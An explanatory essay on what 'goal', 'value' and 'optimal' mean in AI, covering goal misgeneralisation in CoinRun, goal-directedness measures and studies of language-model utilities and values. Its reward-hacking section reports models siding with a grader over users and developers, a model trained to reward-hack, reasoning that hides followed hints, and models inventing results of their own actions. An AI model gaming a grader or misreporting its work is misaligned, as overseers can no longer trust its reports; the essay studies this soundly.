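The idea that behaviour alone can show a machine's purpose came partly from wartime engineering. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay on purpose in animals and machines. They call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They take a goal to be a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.

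They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and relied on examples. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A torpedo that steers towards its target, however, is purposeful in itself. It steers by *negative feedback*, using signals from the target to reduce its error. If the target ship is to the torpedo's left, the torpedo turns left, and it turns less as the error shrinks.

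The essay is slightly inconsistent about whether purpose needs feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but then includes a class of purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast for the snake to correct. The idea of feedback was still useful. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, corrects even harder and swings further each time. The three men noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

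The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticised the essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He noted that it defines behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings, so a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. More seriously, he doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo that misses a ship and sinks ends up in a definite relation to the seabed, but people say its goal was the ship because they know what navies want. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Taylor granted that they had removed some of the difficulties but thought fundamental ones remained.

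Feedback provides at least a partial answer to Taylor. The torpedo turns if the ship moves, but it would not turn to follow a shifting sandbank, and an observer can discover this without knowing anything about navies. The same method can correct the common but careless description of a thermostat's goal as a room at 20 degrees. The thermostat responds to the temperature at its sensor, so a hot lamp beside it will make it switch the heating off while the rest of the room is cold.

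Daniel Dennett holds that people are justified in attributing goals and other mental states to a system when this is useful for predicting what it will do. The system need not use feedback or any other particular mechanism. He calls this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. A spectator who assumes that a chess engine is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, without having seen its code. Assuming that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at a set temperature also gives accurate predictions, but they are hardly better than those made by knowing how the switch works. So judging whether it is useful to attribute a goal requires a comparison with some other way of predicting.

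### The utility function of a falling rock

Without such a comparison, anyone can attribute a goal to anything. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the better ones. Suppose a rock falls off a cliff along some exact path *b*. Define a utility function by

U(*x*) = 1 if *x* = *b*, and U(*x*) = 0 for every other path *x*.

The rock maximises U because its path scores 1 and no path scores higher. The same construction works for a rock that rolls the other way, a chess engine that loses every game and a mouse asleep in a corner. If every possible system maximises some utility function, then learning that a particular system does so gives us no information about it. Nobody can use U to predict the rock's fall either, because they would have to know its path before writing U down.

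*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) tries to turn Dennett's idea into a measure that avoids this result. The measure is how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's behavior, and the goal can concern something other than the system's own actions. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. The proposed utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

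Few real systems are perfect at what they do, so the method considers every level of success that the mouse could have. For each level, it takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, in order to assume as little as possible. With one decision to make, this gives

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how strongly the mouse favours the better outcome. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and if β is very large, it almost always gets the cheese. The method then picks the β that best predicts the real mouse. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, this is ln 2, since 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

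The measure scores a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Someone who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference between the two scores, about 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the measure counts avoidance as well as pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for avoidance.

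They also ran the measure on a program that crosses a small grid to reach a goal at the edge of a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best policy's score fell. A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it.

The method excludes the rock's utility function if the investigator considers only goals about something other than the rock's path. A system also scores zero for goals about anything it can't affect. But the investigator still has to decide what counts as an option. If the rock has only one option, its score can't exceed ln 1, which is 0. The formula also allows the investigator to list "up" and "down" as two options and make the landing place the target. The rock always goes down, so it would then score 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. Kenton and colleagues' experiment would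 expose this mistake, because the rock would fall the same way whatever the consequences. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such experiments might separate true goals from spurious ones.

The paper acknowledges other limits of the measure. Researchers must be able to run different policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be impossible for large systems. A low score may only mean that researchers didn't think to include the right variable. A high score can also be uninformative, since a language model that always gave the same reply to the same prompt would get the maximum score for aiming at its own text.

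Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that heads for the cheese may be after this piece or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. All these goals predict the same run through the maze, and a critic can always add another condition to the goal. They also point out that with two competing mice, each one's best move depends on the other's, and calculating those moves quickly becomes unmanageable.

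An experimenter can distinguish any two of these goals if they predict different behaviour in some situation, for example by replacing the cheese with bread. No finite number of experiments will distinguish them all. Experimenters therefore cannot completely describe a system's goal by measurement, but they can show that a particular description is wrong.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A change of situation can reveal a lot, as a well-known video game experiment shows. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers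 then put it in random places.

The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, reaching the coin had always meant reaching the end, so the rewards didn't favor learning one over the other. Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the behavior. A follow-up on the same problem, *CoinRun* (2023), trained its standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

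Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system in new surroundings keeps its abilities but appears to pursue a different objective from the one its designers intended. It differs from a failure of ability, such as falling into the first pit. It also differs from the problem of a badly chosen reward, because the CoinRun agent was rewarded for exactly what its designers wanted.

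The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to run to the right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times that it got there. The training method also used a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Although the reward was for the coin and the critic's estimates were highest at the wall, the best prediction of the agent's behaviour was that it would keep moving right.

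They got similar results in other games. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Another agent earned rewards for using keys to open chests in levels where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. Both remedies depend on a developer noticing which two things always occur together, which is much easier with a coin and a wall than with travel bookings. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a more general remedy, which trains an agent to reduce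 its largest expected shortfall from the best possible result. This looked promising but did not always prevent the problem.

### Measurements on language models

The CoinRun agents were small networks that could do nothing but play a game. A language model also receives its task in words, which lets researchers ask how hard it works at that task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

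(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. A model could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. To measure a model's ability, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder reaches 18 and the model reaches 17, then the model's score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly but uses its full ability would score 1.

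The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. But all eight models are now old, and the researchers could not test reasoning models systematically because these often invented the results of their own actions.

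Everitt and colleagues use "goal-directedness" differently from MacDermott and colleagues. A mouse with a poor sense of smell that does its best to find cheese would score low on MacDermott's measure and high on Everitt's. Everitt and colleagues also score a model only on the goal in its prompt. They note that developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with a prompt to measure every block ten times. A low score could therefore mean that the model was pursuing a different goal.

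Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress.

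They then trained small networks, called *probes*, to read information from the model's internal activity. One probe reconstructed the map with about 70 per cent accuracy and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Another predicted the model's next move 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. It predicted five moves in a row only 7 per cent of the time, though chance would give 0.1 per cent.

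This is some evidence that the model represents a goal and a rough plan, but a probe can find information that the model does not use. About 83 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, compared with about 87 per cent on the real one, so the real map matched its behaviour slightly better. Arghal and colleagues attribute this partly to reducing a blurred position to a single square. They also tried to change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, but this worked only when they altered every layer of the network at once, and they accept that they have not established a causal link.

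Asking a model what it was trying to do is not a reliable alternative. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models received misleading hints. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model followed the hint, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In the paper's own experiment, a language-model version of CoinRun, the correct answer in the biased training data was always option A, and the model learned to choose answers by position instead of content.

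### Does a trained system aim at reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against the common expectation that a capable system trained by reinforcement learning will try to get as much reward as possible. In the training methods he considered, the reward shapes the policy, but the policy need not represent the reward or seek it. He also argued that reward, unlike a utility function, does not measure how good an outcome is.

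Turner's claim depends on his definition of a *reward optimiser* as a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If developers rewarded such a system for eating pizza, it would give up the pizza to get the reward. A booking agent of this kind would rather tamper with the record of its rewards than book a flight. He did not expect training to produce systems that mainly value reward in this way.

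Turner later added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, without training the system to predict the results of its actions. Gwern Branwen had argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms, as the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records. For example, a program that learned to predict reward and then searched for the action with the highest prediction would literally be selecting its actions for reward. Critics conclude that Turner's argument covers too few systems to be reassuring, but developers have often used policy-gradient methods on language models.

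Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "optimisation target", which can refer to what the training procedure increases or to what the trained policy seeks. Both sides agree that the procedure increases reward. They disagree about what a policy will do when it can get reward only by failing at the task, which is an empirical question.

The experiment is hard to design because a model whose goal is the grader's approval and one whose goal is to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got round this by training models on invented documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader's supposed preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, and the researchers measured how often a model did what each party preferred. Models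 generally sided with the grader more as reinforcement learning progressed. The researchers also trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to *reward-hack*, or earn reward in ways its developers did not intend. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 per cent in the original model and 86 per cent in this version.

Turner has replied to other reports of reward hacking that they usually don't show a program seeking reward for its own sake. A program that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its code, for example, has found an unintended solution. This reply is weaker against the results of Højmark and colleagues, because their models changed their behaviour in response to a belief about the grader. But a model can follow a grader's preference without abandoning the task for reward, and the 86 per cent figure comes from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained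 to hack. The results are evidence against assuming that a trained model ignores reward, but they don't show that most models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense.

### What a claim about a goal should include

Someone who says a machine has a goal should say which of the five things they mean, since each needs different evidence. A designer's intention is in a design document or the designer's head, and the request and the reward are usually recorded. A claim about an internal representation needs evidence that changing the representation changes what the system does. A claim about behaviour needs at least one rival description and a situation in which the two descriptions predict different behaviour.

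A developer could test the booking agent by putting a cheaper flight on the second page of results and a direct flight for ten euros more on the first. An agent that seeks the lowest fare anywhere would book the cheaper flight, and one that seeks a comfortable trip would probably book the direct one. If it books the nine-hour stopover again, "the lowest fare on the first page" remains the best description of its goal so far.

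| Sense of "goal" | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designers intended | A comfortable room | A strong player | Travellers who enjoy their trips and return |
| What the user asked for | 20 degrees on the dial | A game, perhaps at an easy level | A trip to Lisbon in May, not too expensive |
| What training rewarded | Nothing, as there was no training | Winning, if it learned by reinforcement; otherwise nothing | A confirmation page and an approving reviewer |
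| What it represents internally | The setting on the dial | The scores it gives to positions | Unknown until somebody tests it |
| What best predicts its behaviour | 20 degrees at the sensor | Winning, at full strength | Perhaps the lowest fare on the first page |

The thermostat's entries are so similar that people can usually speak of "its goal" without confusion. The chess engine's entries differ when a parent sets it to an easy level for a child, because it then plays moves that a program trying to win would reject. For the booking agent, the word "goal" alone is ambiguous from the start, and a developer who reports that "the agent's goal is to find good trips" may be describing only what the company hopes for.

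## What does "value" mean in AI?

If a booking agent's goal is to find good trips, its developer still has to say what makes a trip good. People in AI usually discuss that question using the word "value", which has at least five senses. In reinforcement learning, value is a system's expected total reward. In decision theory, it is a number that represents somebody's ranking of outcomes. Economists often mean what a person prefers, moral philosophers mean what is good or worth caring about, and psychologists mean the priorities that stay stable through a person's life.

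### One recommender, five senses

Suppose a video app receives a reward of 1 each time its user, Nadia, clicks on a video it has suggested, and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a situation is the total reward the system can expect from that point on if it follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, and γ (gamma) is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1 that an engineer chooses. With a discount of 0.9, the first click counts for 1, the second for 0.9 and the third for 0.81. If Nadia never stops clicking, the value is

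1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If Nadia has a one-in-five chance of leaving after each click, the value falls to 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6. If the first video answers her question and she puts the phone away, the value is 1. In this sense, keeping her clicking endlessly is worth ten times as much as giving her what she came for. With a discount of 0.5, the same endless session would be worth 2.

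Decision theorists start instead from a person's choices between gambles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the four axioms of the standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The person can rank any two gambles (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). Her preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities (continuity). Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles does not change which she prefers (independence). Anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if she were maximising the average of some utility function.

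Suppose Nadia's best evening is one video and an early night, her worst is clicking until two in the morning, and an evening without the app comes in between. Suppose also that the best has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If she is indifferent between the evening without the app and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best and a 0.3 chance of the worst, the middle evening has a utility of 0.7. Replacing the 1 and 0 with 50 and 20 gives the middle evening a utility of 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 41, and the numbers still represent the same choices. Utility, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, has an arbitrary scale and zero point, so it makes no sense to say that one evening has twice as much utility for Nadia as another. Comparing her utility with somebody else's requires a further assumption.

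Rewards are less flexible than utilities. Subtracting 2 from the utility of every evening would not change any preference among them. But if an engineer subtracts 2 from the reward for every click, each click earns −1 and the endless session is worth −10, so the app would do best to send Nadia away at once.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three meanings of *preferring* something: being disposed to choose it, liking it more, and judging it better all things considered. At one in the morning Nadia may be disposed to click on the next video, even though she no longer enjoys the videos much and judges that she ought to be asleep. Any of these preferences can also differ from what is *good* for her. For example, she may think her late nights are harmless when they are making her ill.

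Psychologists use "value" to mean something that changes more slowly than any of this. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) reports that Milton Rokeach described values as standards that guide ongoing activities, and that Shalom Schwartz described them as "transcending specific actions and situations". If Nadia has put her family and her health first for twenty years, those are her values in this sense, even if she acts against them on one bad night.

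The app's value of 10 doesn't show what Nadia prefers or what is good for her. Suppose her brother Karim clicks just as much. He is recovering from an operation, can't sleep, enjoys every video and would tell the app to carry on. Nadia wishes she could stop and has an exam in the morning. The value is 10 in both cases, so that number alone can't distinguish Karim's situation from Nadia's.

To draw such a conclusion, a developer needs an extra premise, such as that people click on what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many papers on recommenders assume something similar, treating the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one she finds most rewarding. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) rejects the premise because clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect her values.

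### Gabriel's six targets for alignment

"Aligning AI with human values" is at least as ambiguous as "value". The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls "value" a "place-holder for many things". He compares three well-known statements of the aim. Norbert Wiener wrote of the purpose "we really desire", a set of principles from a conference at Asilomar spoke of human values, and a group of AI researchers wrote of the user's intentions. They sound alike, but a system could satisfy one and fail the others. Gabriel separates six possible targets and finds a difficulty with each:

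| Target | What the video app would do for Nadia | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Exactly what she types | Literal obedience can be disastrous, as it was for King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant by what she typed | She may intend something misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What her past behaviour suggests she would choose | People choose things that harm themselves or others |
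| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | A rational and informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | What is in her interest may be wrong or unfair to others |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | People disagree about the principles and about who should choose them |

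His longest criticism is of revealed preferences. An addict's behaviour reveals a preference for the drug. Some people have preferences about how strangers conduct their private lives, or want others to fail. People also adapt to deprivation, so someone who has never had much may ask for little, and a system that satisfied her preferences would help to keep things as they are. And as with the mouse and the cheese, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

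Gabriel favours the last target because principles can combine the other targets. A principle might tell the app to follow Nadia's instructions unless doing so would harm somebody. He doesn't think developers must first settle whether objective moral facts exist, since in practice they could align a system only with people's *beliefs* about what is good. He sees the main task as finding a fair way to choose principles when people disagree.

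Technical terms can hide which of these targets someone has chosen. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function could, with minor modifications, encode any of the six. A company that says it trained its app on "a reward that reflects human values" may have used Nadia's clicks, a panel's moral judgements or an estimate of her health.

### The case against treating preferences as values

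Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that most work on alignment treats values as preferences, often without saying so. They call this approach *preferentist* and identify four theses in it, all of which they reject as general claims. The first two are that people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences and that rational agents maximise expected utility. The other two are that an AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as well as possible, and with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

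One objection is that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reason. Suppose Nadia picks a documentary over a comedy. She may have wanted something honest, something short, or something her mother had mentioned, and each reason would lead to a different choice from tomorrow's list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people build their preferences out of such reasons, using concepts like honesty, health and humour that both describe a thing and evaluate it. Philosophers call these concepts *thick*, in contrast to *thin* ones like "better than", which only evaluate. A system that learns only someone's ranking has to guess how that ranking extends to new cases.

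They also argue that people sometimes have no ranking to learn. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. If she regarded them as exactly equal, adding a hundred euros to one should make her prefer it, but it may well not. No utility function can represent this, because it gives each option a single number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are equal.

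Preferences also change, and a recommender can change them. If Nadia gradually comes to want whatever the app can most easily supply, her preferences will be better satisfied at the end of the year than at the start. Some changes like this are harmless, such as acquiring a taste for jazz, but others are manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find that there is no settled way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. A person's preferences aren't enough to settle the question, because she might object to the change beforehand and approve of it afterward.

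Some researchers would align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as the standard of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on these standards.

### In defence of preferences

A defender of preferences can reply that the recommender example shows only that clicks are a poor measure of preferences. Nadia judges, all things considered, that she should be asleep, so if the app keeps her awake, it fails to satisfy her preference in that sense. The remedy is better evidence about what she prefers, such as asking her the next day. Many of the mistakes Gabriel describes also disappear if the system aims at what she would want with full information.

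A second consideration is who decides what is good for Nadia. If the app's developer overrides her choices for the sake of her well-being, someone at the company has to make that judgment, and they may be wrong or stand to gain from the answer. Her preferences, by contrast, are her own. They are also available as data, and Gabriel grants that a system that attends to them can react quickly and avoid doing things nobody wanted.

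Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that in narrow contexts without sharp moral dilemmas, people are usually willing to weigh their values against one another, so a single reward function can represent the result. Their examples include planning travel, buying groceries and doing maths homework. A booking agent that learned how many euros the traveller would pay to avoid a night in an airport would be learning most of what it needed.

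The defence works less well for a system that someone uses every day for years, because the system helps to produce the preferences people would use to judge it. Full information doesn't solve this problem, or the problem of a person who knowingly wants to hurt somebody. Preferences are good evidence of what people value, especially within a single task, but these cases count against defining value as preference.

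### Do language models have values?

Researchers have also looked for values in the models themselves. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", drawn from a set of 500. The model had to say which state of the world it would prefer, and could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers put each pair in both orders and for most experiments asked each question ten times. They then gave every outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, chosen so that

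P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

fitted the answers as closely as possible. The function Φ turns the gap between the means into a probability, 0.5 for no gap and close to 1 for a large one. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

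The study uses "value" in the decision theorist's sense. It measures stated preferences and summarises them as utilities, but doesn't show that the models care about anything or have the lasting priorities that psychologists study. This matters for its most alarming result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this rate by fitting curves to GPT-4o's choices about different numbers of lives in each country and calculating where the curves met. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. Anyone who claims that the curves show the model's real values and that the denial conceals them needs evidence that the curves predict what the model does when it has a decision to make. The painting test comes closer to providing that evidence, but it still only tests answers to questions.

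Critics have focused on how much the answers depend on the way researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the fifteen countries in the comparison. A researcher who used only one format could therefore conclude that a model shares one country's outlook when another format would have suggested a different country's. The surveys measure stated opinions, and in this study those opinions were not stable enough to count as values in the psychologist's sense.

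Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They found that when GPT-4o had to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it chose the option labelled "A" regardless of the order. It always chose the money when the amount was 10,000 dollars and the car when it was 1,000. They interpreted always choosing "A" as how the model expresses indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as an even split. Their fitted utilities for GPT-4o and a smaller version also stayed much the same across seven languages, typing errors and different option labels.

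Letting a model decline to choose is a harder test. Khan and colleagues report that the broad findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say that it was indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent across models. Averaging does not solve this problem, because "depends" is not the same as an even split between the options. It may be closer to the emigrant's case, in which no ranking exists. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another possibility, that a model's choices follow several rankings, which describe them better than a single ranking does.

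Neutral answers do not show that a model has no preference, because developers may have trained it to avoid taking sides. It might still consistently favour one group when a task forces it to choose. Forced choices are a better guide to how a model would allocate ambulances, while questions that let it stay neutral are a better guide to whether it will volunteer an opinion.

Huang and colleagues at Anthropic studied values in conversations instead of using questionnaires. They took 700,000 conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies called for interpretation more than for facts. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to guide a reply. If a user complained about his job and Claude suggested that he propose a new role for himself, that might count as "personal agency". Claude models extracted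 the values, and human reviewers who checked a sample judged them accurate 98.8 per cent of the time.

The method produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). Others depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries", which appeared disproportionately in advice about relationships. In the 3.0 per cent of conversations where Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted, ethical values tended to become explicit.

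Huang and colleagues compare the values that recur in every context to the stable values of Schwartz's theory, and say that they may guide Claude in a similar way. The comparison is loose because the study measured a quality of the replies, and even an instruction manual can be clear and thorough without having priorities. For a psychologist, a value is revealed when acting on it means giving something up, so the 3 per cent of conversations with a conflict are better evidence than the other 97 per cent. The study is also limited because Claude did the labelling and, as the researchers acknowledge, may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own replies.

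### Which sense, whose values, what measurement

The traveller who complained that his booking agent "does not share human values" could mean that it misjudged his preferences, in this case how much he would pay to sleep in his own bed. He can correct that by naming a price. He could also mean that the agent hid the nine-hour stopover, which would be wrong even if he turned out not to mind the wait.

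He should also say whose values he means. The airline, the booking company, the other passengers and the people who live under the flight path have conflicting values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to consider a single operator. Bruiger attributes an AI tool's values, like its goals, to its programmers. But it is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted GPT-4o's exchange rate between lives, so a system's answers may not express anyone's values in any sense that a person would recognise.

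Finally, a claim about values needs a measurement that fits the sense of "value" it uses. Developers sometimes have a language model turn a request like "not too expensive" into sums of money. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that such judgements do not fit one stable utility in dollars. A booking company would do better to check the model's figures against what the traveller pays when he can see all the flights. Similarly, the number of clicks in Nadia's app measures only the app's reward. If its makers claim that it "learns what you value", they could ask her the next morning whether she is glad she watched, which would measure a considered preference. They could also find out whether regular users sleep worse, which would bear on their well-being.

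## What makes a decision or a system optimal?

Mathematicians use "optimal" for the best member of a set by some measure. A claim that something is optimal is incomplete until somebody names the objective, the options, what the chooser knows, and how much time or computing the chooser can use. Changing any of these can change which option is optimal. The word sounds more exact than "intelligence" or "value" because of its mathematical use, but a booking company that promises customers the "optimal" trip needs to specify more than what makes a trip good.

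### One choice and several verdicts

Suppose the booking agent can buy a ticket tonight at 5 euros off, or wait to see whether the airline holds a sale tomorrow. The sale would take 20 euros off, but its probability is only 0.3, and without it the traveller will pay full price.

On average, waiting saves 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6 euros, so an agent that maximises expected savings will wait. A traveller who can't afford the full price may care more about the worst case, which is a saving of 5 if the agent buys now and 0 if it waits. A third criterion is based on *regret*, the difference between the saving from the best available choice and the saving from the choice made. If the agent buys now and the sale happens, the regret is 15. If it waits and there is no sale, the regret is 5. Someone who wants to minimise the largest possible regret will therefore wait.

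Now suppose the agent has to read the conditions of the sale before it can use the sale, and that reading them costs 2 euros in computing. Waiting is then worth 6 − 2 = 4 euros on average, so the agent should buy now.

| Criterion | Buy now | Wait | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected saving | 5 | 6 | Wait |
| Best worst case | 5 | 0 | Buy now |
| Smallest maximum regret | 15 | 5 | Wait |
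| Highest expected saving, if evaluating the sale costs 2 | 5 | 4 | Buy now |

The last row assumes that paying the 2 euros doesn't tell the agent whether the sale will happen. If it did, the agent could wait only when a sale was coming, and would save 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 − 2 = 7.5 euros on average, more than with either original choice. Whether a decision was optimal also depends on what the agent knew at the time, so an agent that waited and got no discount may still have made the optimal decision.

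By this criterion, the best choice can even depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose a rival airline will give 18 euros off, but only if the first airline holds no sale. The largest regret is now 15 euros for buying tonight, 18 for waiting and 20 for choosing the rival. Adding the rival's offer has made buying tonight the best choice, even though the offer itself ranks last.

Sometimes there is no best option. Suppose a voucher is worth 100 − 100/*n* euros on day *n* and nothing if it is never used. Using it a day later is always better, but never using it yields nothing. To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires utility functions to be continuous, a condition that this voucher violates.

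### Bellman optimality, regret and Pareto optimality

Most decisions that AI systems make come in sequences. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to solve many such problems by working backwards. Suppose the airline may hold its sale on either of the next two days, with probability 0.3 each day. The agent can take the 5-euro discount tonight or wait, and if no sale comes tomorrow, it faces the same choice tomorrow night. Waiting tomorrow night is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 euros, which is more than the discount. Waiting tonight is therefore worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 6 = 10.2 euros, so the agent should wait.

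The same reasoning works for any number of steps:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

Here V\*(s) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from situation s. It equals the immediate reward r for the best action a, plus the value of each situation s′ that might follow, weighted by its probability P and the discount γ. A policy is *Bellman-optimal* if it always picks an action that achieves this maximum. Chess programmers have used similar backward reasoning to build tables of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces.

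The equation takes the rewards and probabilities as given. If the real chance of a sale is 0.2, waiting one night is worth only 4, and the policy that was optimal in the agent's model is not optimal in the world.

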